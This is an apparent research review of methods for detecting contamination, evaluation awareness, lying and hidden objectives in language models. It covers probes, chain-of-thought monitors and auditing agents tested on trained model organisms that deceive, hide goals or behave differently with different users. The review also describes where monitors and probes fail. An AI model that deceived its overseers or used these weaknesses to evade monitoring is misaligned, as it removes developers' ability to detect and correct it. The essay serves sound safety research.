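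The control therefore uses both random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from the surface differences between the sets. Only the probe's advantage over that classifier could be a sign of memory. Even this advantage is hard to interpret, because in simulations without contamination, testing its size directly gave false alarms in 3% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the control set the analyst chose. Braun instead tests how the advantage changes from layer to layer.

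The probe also has to read the model's state before the answer appears. A state that includes the answer can reveal how well the model does on the question. Contamination improves that performance, so the probe would detect the higher score without explaining it.

Braun cites an earlier probe with an AUROC of 0.698 on sets split by date. AUROC is the probability that a tool scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The same probe reached only 0.540 and 0.519 on deliberately contaminated models when both sets came from the same dataset. Braun's own method screened out the date-based sets as unsuitable and found no contamination in four well-matched comparisons. But it also found none in the deliberately contaminated models, so its negative results can't rule out contamination.

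### What a random direction rules out

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It worries developers because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open-weight models. They computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At the best layer, this direction distinguished real users' prompts from those of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. A control with a random probe indicated that the separation was specific to this direction.

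The useful result from a random-direction control is the share of random directions that separate the two sets of prompts as well as the trained direction does. Their average AUROC is uninformative because it is 0.5 however different the sets are. If a direction v has an AUROC of A, the opposite direction −v has an AUROC of 1 − A, and both are equally likely to be drawn.

If none do, the trained direction carries information about the difference between the two sets. But benchmark questions differ from users' messages in style, length and subject, and a direction can reflect these differences without the model representing that it is being tested. A text-only classifier would show how well such differences separate the two sets.

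Heidari and colleagues also checked whether the models' responses mentioned being tested on the prompts that the direction marked as test-like. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in all models and layers, and in four of the six models its peak was below that of random directions. These low correlations don't settle whether the direction measures awareness, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no sign of awareness, so there was little variation to correlate with. Steering four of the models along the direction increased mentions of being tested, but it may have just made the topic of testing more likely to come up.

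### A model that marks its own suspicion

The missing information is whether the model took each prompt for a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to supply this information by putting the sign § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test or the sign in its reasoning. (A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a property they want to study.) They then tried to predict the sign from activations, using tools built on the original model, which had never learned what § meant.

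The table shows AUROCs just before the model starts to reason. The first column uses a direction from earlier work, and Heidari and colleagues took their prompt pairs from the same work. The other columns show the best of ten probes, the best of 22 Jacobian Lens readouts and the best of 18 ways of questioning an Activation Oracle. The Jacobian Lens uses an average linear approximation of the remaining layers to turn a state into scores for words, here words about evaluation and deployment.

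| Prompts | Direction from prompt pairs | Best probe | Best lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real users) | 0.477 | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 0.931 | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.443 | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.485 | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The 0.931 is less impressive than it looks because every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. None of the tools in the table beat that. Training the oracle added little to its median, since the same base model without that training reached 0.580 with its own best readout.

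Picking the best of many options inflates these scores, yet no tool worked reliably on all four sets. But the sign is an imperfect label. The model produced it on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but on only 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. It appeared more often where the original model had commented that a question looked like a test item (a correlation of 0.42), but not where the original model had suspected a request's purpose (−0.09). A tool that detected suspicion of a safety test would therefore have scored poorly. The sign also depended on more than format, because telling the model it was not in an evaluation cut the rate to below 1% on every set where Donnelly and colleagues tried this.

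### How strong the text-only baseline has to be

The simplest text-only baseline counts words, and it is worth running because it can score well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) from word patterns alone. A probe with a similar score on those tasks gives no reason to look inside the model.

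On some other tasks, probes outperform text baselines. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a request calls for along three dimensions. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes got all three right 60.45% of the time, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for three text baselines. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word-statistics classifier also did significantly worse than the best probe.

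*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns this comparison into a rule that a probe is evidence of information inside the model if and only if it beats both always guessing the most common answer and a classifier that uses the prompt's text. This rule sets too low a bar when the classifier is weak. For example, a classifier based on word counts misses that "not bad" is praise, which any competent language model can detect. Beating that classifier may show only that the target model processes text better than word counts do.

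The baseline should therefore understand text about as well as the target model does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* objected that its text baseline was an embedding model with only 22 million parameters. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used an eight-billion-parameter text encoder as the baseline in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. Their probes on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B predicted each model's task choices better than probes on the encoder did.

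Gilg and colleagues made a more informative comparison by changing the model's preferences. They gave Gemma harmful and harmless tasks, once in its usual character and once with instructions to play an evil one.

| Average score for harmful minus harmless tasks | Usual assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma came to favour the harmful tasks. The encoder's score moved the same way without changing sign, though it did change sign in another test, where the prompt ordered the model to lie. So part of the shift can be inferred from the text. An intervention provides stronger evidence. When the probe's direction was added to one task and subtracted from the other, the probability that Gemma chose the first task varied between about 0.01 and 0.99, depending on the strength and sign. A random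 direction of the same size had no effect.

### Deception probes and their margin over text

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of deception probes so far in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model states something it believes to be false, and then used the probes to catch AI agents that pursue a hidden side task. The best text monitors had access to the agent's actions but not its reasoning.

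| Test environment | Best probe, AUROC | Best action-only monitor, AUROC | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.010 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.004 |

The margin is larger at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. With a threshold that flags 1% of innocent steps, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's suspicious steps than a text monitor did.

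It isn't clear how much of this margin comes from the agent's state. The text monitors did not see the agent's system prompt. If that is where the agent learned of its side task, its activations carry a trace of an instruction the monitors never saw. The probes also learned from training examples. In addition, API providers blocked many requests to some of the strongest text monitors. A text model that saw the full prompt and trained on the same examples would be a closer match to the probes.

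Hollinsworth and colleagues also built a test that no text monitor can pass. Two models deny having a hidden goal in the same words, but only one has the goal, so only its denial is a lie. A monitor that reads only the text must give both denials the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe reached 0.995. The information it used must come from the models, though the probe could be responding to a topic on which one model had more training.

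The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 on two others, and 0.63 on the last. A simpler method did equally well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This method's median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Much of what the probe detects is therefore available from the model's output probabilities.

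Earlier results on seven of these models were much worse. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide a belief or goal and measured detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of lies and of honest answers classified correctly. One published probe fell from 0.85 on models instructed to lie to 0.52 on the trained liars, and a new probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the target's reasoning scored 0.82, but the comparison favours it because they kept only cases where the belief was visible in the reasoning. The later probes used far more training data and several layers, and AUROC is more lenient than balanced accuracy because it does not require a threshold that works in the new setting.

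### The channel test

For a language-model monitor, the equivalent of a text-only baseline is to show the same monitor progressively more of the record. Suppose a monitor judges 100 runs of a coding agent, half of which involve cheating, with the following results.

| What the monitor sees | Correct verdicts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (guessing) | 50 | |
| The task | 70 | 20 |
| The task and the actions | 88 | 18 |
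| The task, the actions and the reasoning | 93 | 5 |

Of the 43 points by which the monitor's 93% accuracy exceeds guessing, 20 come from knowing which tasks models tend to cheat on, and would be there even if the monitor had never observed this agent. The gain attributed to each channel also depends on the order in which the channels are added. If the actions and the reasoning reveal the same cheating, whichever is added first is credited with detecting it, so it helps to test each channel alone as well.

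Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit on what reasoning can add. Let X be the prompt, Z the written reasoning and Y the property of interest, such as whether the code cheats. For ideal monitors,

uplift = accuracy with X and Z − accuracy with X alone

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X))

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the information that the reasoning provides about Y once the prompt is known, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If it is 0.02 nats, the reasoning can add at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. If it is zero, any success the monitor has must come from the prompt. The reasoning can shape the output without helping the monitor, for example when it determines which algorithm the model uses but not whether the code cheats.

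Real monitors can misread the reasoning or misjudge the behaviour that follows from it. In theory, a copy of the target avoids misreading the reasoning because it can work out what the target would do next. Its verdict then depends on its own weights as well as the written reasoning.

### Comparisons of actions and reasoning

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* is the main study of this kind. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), it compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages. Each monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that watching the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. Guan,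 Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so other researchers could add a monitor that sees only the task.

The wording of the monitor's question can create part of the gain from showing it the reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) asks the monitor whether the agent explicitly stated the user's guess and used it as a reason for its answer. A monitor without the reasoning will rarely find such a statement, even if the guess did determine the answer. The prompt also gives the monitor the correct answer in addition to the task.

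*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) counts how often models admit, in their reasoning and in their answers, that a misleading hint influenced them. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning contained an admission, the answer did not, so a monitor that reads only answers would miss it. Only the answer contained an admission in 0.5% of cases. Reading the reasoning as well therefore reveals many more admissions. In 11.8% of all influenced cases, neither contained one, so a monitor that reads text would have no admission to find.

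A monitor may do better when it can read a model's reasoning, but this doesn't show that the reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) both treat these as separate questions. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) more directly compared a model's written reasoning with what influenced its answer. They labelled a model as influenced by a hint if adding the hint raised the probability of the suggested answer by enough, and trained a probe to predict this label. When the probe detected influence in Llama or Gemma, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 23.1% to 28.6% of cases. These labels are better than labels based on the source of the prompt because they come from the model's own behaviour. But the probe could still be detecting hard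 questions, on which hints probably work more often. Its accuracy was 0.83 to 0.91 across the study's tasks, so its errors may also explain some of the disagreement with the written reasoning.

How much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning also changes between models. The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's finding that its Astra model's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. A channel test on one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

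### When the source of the verdict matters

One can reply that a monitor only has to catch bad behaviour, regardless of how it does so. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, meaning that a detector can contribute to an audit even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying. I think this is right for a filter that sends suspicious transcripts to a person. If word patterns catch nearly all jailbreaks, a developer should use them, since they take almost no compute.

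The reply fails when the monitor is used where the shortcut no longer correlates with the behaviour. The direction that ranked BBH prompts almost perfectly was no better than chance on real users' messages. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that system prompt design explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, more than the training data or the layer. A good score on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect a new kind of deception, unless researchers know what the probe responds to.

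It also fails for claims about belief or intent. Cooney and colleagues' "strong hope" is that a detector could support a statement such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability, which they consider far out of reach. To test such a detector, researchers need models whose beliefs they have already verified, and verifying a belief that a model denies is itself a form of lie detection. Hollinsworth and colleagues do not try to detect intent, and most of their training labels can be determined from the transcript alone.

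One of their models secretly promoted a cloud provider to business customers and behaved normally with free users. Its probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers, but flagged only 2% when free users asked about the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to free users. If so, the probe was right in both cases, but a developer who had tested only the free version would still have missed the goal.

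## When an AI auditor reports a hidden objective, where did the finding come from?

Unlike a monitor, which judges only the transcripts it receives, an auditing agent chooses its own questions. An agent investigating the model that secretly promoted a cloud provider could have posed as both a free user and a business customer. This freedom helps agents find objectives that nobody thought to test for, but it also creates more ways for a finding to come from something other than the target model.

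### How an agent runs an audit

For the benchmark *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and has learned not to confess it. Their agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, works as follows:

1. Its instructions tell it to find the behaviour that researchers planted in the target.
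2. It chats with the target. It can write the system prompt, send messages and continue conversations. In most experiments it also has one extra tool, such as an SAE or an Activation Oracle.
3. It forms hypotheses from the answers and the tool's output, then tests them with further questions.
4. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the behaviour.
5. Another language model, the judge, compares the guesses with the true behaviour. The audit succeeds if any of the ten matches.

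At several points, the agent can arrive at a finding without learning anything from the target's activations.

- Hints in the instructions. An agent that expects a planted behaviour will keep looking until it has a candidate. All 56 targets do have one, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would accuse a harmless model.
- The agent's own knowledge. Researchers publish their test models and often reuse the same kinds of behaviour, so an agent may guess "flattery" because flattery is a common choice.
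- Leading questions. A target may play along when the agent asks which country it secretly serves.
- Text supplied on the target's behalf. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. A target that has to continue "My secret goal is" will probably name a goal whether or not it has one. Steering can have a similar effect. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have.
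- A lenient judge. Suppose that each guess had an independent 5% chance of matching. At least one of ten would then match in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of audits. The real chance is unknown, which makes a success rate hard to interpret on its own.

### An agent that already knows the answer

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case of prior knowledge. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 had to explain the components of six circuits (groups of components that carry out a task together). Human researchers had already published explanations of all six. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a published role.

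The agent seemed to do well, but Claude could list the heads of the best-known circuit, for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, and describe their roles without running any experiment. It didn't mention during the analysis that it recognised the task. GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing the circuit. In some cases the matching was also easy. One circuit had only two published roles, so a random guess would be right about half the time.

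To find out whether the agent relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues mixed their results with scrambled versions:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

Accuracy barely changed at moderate values of α and fell sharply above 0.7. An agent working purely from memory would not have got worse, so this one did use the evidence. The flat part of the curve could mean that the agent fell back on memory or that it could still detect the real pattern despite the noise. Running the agent with no results would help measure what it can do from memory and guesswork.

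### Traces of narrow training

A tool can also reveal something real about the target that isn't its objective. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had received extra training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and calculated the average difference in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

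δ_j = average of (h_trained − h_original) at token j

They used Patchscopes to turn this difference into a list of likely words. They also added a multiple of the difference to the trained model's state while the model answered ordinary requests. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and adding the difference changed a joke about a barista into one about a "cozy cat coffee".

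An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could send five prompts to both models. Comparison agents instead saw ordinary answers to the same requests and could send up to 50 prompts. A judge graded each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually required identifying the general subject, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
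|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences therefore succeeded more than twice as often on the broad objective. The paper reports a more than 30-fold advantage on specific details, but this ratio comes from dividing by a rate close to zero, so the gap of 29 percentage points is more informative.

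All the agents in this comparison used GPT-5, so its general knowledge can't explain the gap. The web texts had nothing to do with the training subject, so the tool can't have picked up the subject from its input. The information must have come from the difference between the two models.

It is unclear whether the agent found an objective or only the subject of the training data. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict those texts better by representing baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the state along δ with its value from the original model. Predictions got worse on the training texts, so the model was using this part of its state. In two of three models, predictions on ordinary web text improved. A model trained on reports that condemn sabotage might have much the same trace as one trained to commit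 sabotage.

The traces also depend on how narrow the training is. Ordinary chat training left few or none. When the researchers mixed the training text with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade was above 2. An auditor of a commercial model should therefore expect much weaker results from this method than those in the table.

### The same agent with and without a tool

Some of the earliest evidence about audits comes from human teams. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Three of four teams found the objective without knowing in advance what to look for. This shows that an audit can succeed, but four results are too few to separate the value of a tool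 from the skill of the team using it, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer.

An AI agent can start each audit afresh. *AuditBench* runs the same agent 16 times on each target with each tool, and compares the results with those of an agent that can only chat with the target.

| What the agent has besides chat | Audits that succeed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Automatically written texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
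| Automatically written conversations in which the target plays the user | 53.2% |
| Automatically written openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Their advantage is largest on targets that learned their behaviour from documents describing it. When such a target continues raw text, it may reproduce parts of those documents. The finding then comes from the target's weights, but the agent may have read a description of the behaviour instead of observing it.

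Tools that use activations helped on some targets. The chat-only agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 when it had an SAE and 14 when it had an Activation Oracle. The SAE's latents pointed the agent to regulation, but the evidence for the bias came from the target's behaviour when the agent questioned it. On models with the stronger training against confession, however, activation tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on average.

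A tool that makes no difference may still contain useful information, because the agent may not have used it. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the target to continue a text but had to write that text itself, it never used the tool. Tools can also distract agents from questioning the target. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned it about a third as often as chat-only agents did.

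A gain from a tool is hard to interpret if the agent could have got the same information by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, using a hidden rule. Some models learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some weren't trained to explain it. An agent saw ten decisions, usually with one other source of information, and had to predict the rest. The table gives the agent's accuracy in per cent.

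| Additional information | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| None, but a program that searches for decision trees replaces the agent | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributes to the decision. It was the most useful tool when the model's explanations were absent or false. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained a further 55.5% of the variation in relevance patching scores, beyond what the fact's identity and value explained. For the SAE and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's state directly into word scores, the figure was at most 2.3%. These two tools mostly detected which facts the model had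 encoded rather than which it used.

The program in the last row has no access to the model's internals, but it is built on the correct assumption that the rule is a decision tree. With false explanations, it does almost as well as relevance patching. Knowing how the researchers built the test can therefore help nearly as much as the best tool, and an agent might get that knowledge from its instructions or from published papers.

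The target's written reasoning can also be a major source of the finding. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 medical models with planted biases about patients' race, sex or age. The auditing agent started with ten of the model's own biased answers, which is a strong hint. Without activation tools, its success correlated at 0.79 with how often the target's reasoning openly relied on the bias. All three activation tools helped with the racial bias, but steering reduced recovery of the age bias. The training method also affected what the tools could recover, so a result for one set of test models may not hold for another.

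All of these targets acquired their behaviour through deliberate training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead collected odd behaviours that ordinary models already had. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made that error in 1 of 30. A predictor agent read the original transcript and estimated whether such an edit would change the behaviour.

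Activation Oracles, NLAs and SAEs gave the predictor no advantage over the transcript alone. The tools influenced its answers, but misled it about as much as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but for the edits that mattered, the NLA's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. I think this is the more relevant result for audits of commercial models, although predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden objective.

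### Controls that audits can borrow

Comparing an agent with and without a tool doesn't show why the tool helped. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), a study of introspection, uses stricter controls. Ferrara altered the activations of eight models and asked them whether anything had changed. A model might correctly answer "yes" without introspecting, because it always says yes, notices general damage or infers the change from its own odd output. Ferrara designed a control for each possibility.

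- Sham runs ask the same questions but alter nothing. Let H be the share of altered runs in which the model reports a change, and F the share of sham runs. The score is d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It is zero whenever H equals F, so always answering "yes" earns nothing.
- Impact-matched perturbations change the state in a random direction, with a strength that disturbs the model's next-word predictions as much as the real alteration does. Matching only the size of the change isn't enough, because a random direction usually does less damage.
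- A text-only observer is an unaltered copy of the model that sees only the visible text. The altered model has to do better than this observer for its report to count as information from inside.

In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 pairs of runs from two models, the reports had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is practically chance. Two checks show that the test could have detected accurate reports. A model trained to report such changes was right in all 100 altered and all 100 sham runs, and linear probes on the two models' activations detected the alteration with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

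Ferrara did not fully carry out the design. Ferrara matched on impact for one model, overshot by about 40% for another and did not attempt matching for the other six. Ferrara also used the weakest of the three planned observers. These shortfalls matter little for a negative result, but a positive one would have needed the stronger controls.

In an audit, a target without a hidden objective can serve as a sham run. A target trained equally strongly on related but harmless material corresponds to a matched perturbation, and an agent without activation tools corresponds to the text-only observer.

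### A controlled audit

These controls can be combined into one experiment:

1. Train 100 planted targets with a variety of hidden objectives, and check that they act on them. This check is necessary. In *AuditBench*, according to *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only 7 of 13 models based on Qwen3-14B passed it. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model.
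2. Train 100 plain targets by the same method on harmless data.
3. Train 100 topic-matched targets on texts that discuss the same objectives as other systems' behaviour, and check that the targets don't adopt them.
4. Audit every target with the same agent under three conditions: without the tool, with the tool's real output, and with output that the tool produced for a planted target with a different objective.
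5. Tell the agent that the target may or may not have a hidden objective. Let it report one objective or none.
6. Use a judge that doesn't know the condition. Count correct objectives, wrong objectives and accusations against harmless targets.

The scrambled control here swaps in the tool's output for another target. That output looks as plausible as the real output, so the agent can't dismiss it as noise. The swap also directly tests whether the agent relies on the tool, because an agent that trusts it will often report the other target's objective.

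The following numbers are invented to illustrate how to read such an experiment. Each is out of 100 targets.

| Condition | Planted: right objective | Planted: wrong objective | Plain: accused | Topic-matched: accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Tool A, real output | 65 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| Tool A, swapped output | 38 | 35 | 34 | 35 |
| Tool B, real output | 65 | 20 | 30 | 31 |
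| Tool B, swapped output | 62 | 22 | 31 | 30 |

Both tools raise the number of correct findings from 40 to 65, so comparing results with and without each tool would rate them equally. If the agent instead receives Tool B's output for another model, the number falls by only 3. This is well within chance, since the standard error is about 7 if the two conditions are treated as independent samples. Tool B probably helps by making the agent search longer or consider more possibilities. The same swap lowers Tool A's number by 27, so most of Tool A's benefit depends on information about the particular target.

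The last column shows that Tool A mostly reveals what the training texts were about. With the tool, the agent accuses 48 topic-matched targets, compared with 12 without it. It also accuses more planted targets, 77 compared with 55, but the difference between planted and topic-matched targets falls from 43 to 29. So although Tool A helps the agent name objectives, it makes the agent worse at telling whether a model has one.

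False accusations matter even more when hidden objectives are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models have a hidden objective and the rest resemble the plain targets. With Tool A, the agent would identify 65 hidden objectives correctly, name the wrong objective for 12 models and accuse 1,188 harmless models, so about 5% of its accusations would be right. The share would be about 4% without a tool and 2% with Tool B. At these rates, an accusation is a reason to test the model's behaviour further, but not enough to conclude that it has a hidden objective.
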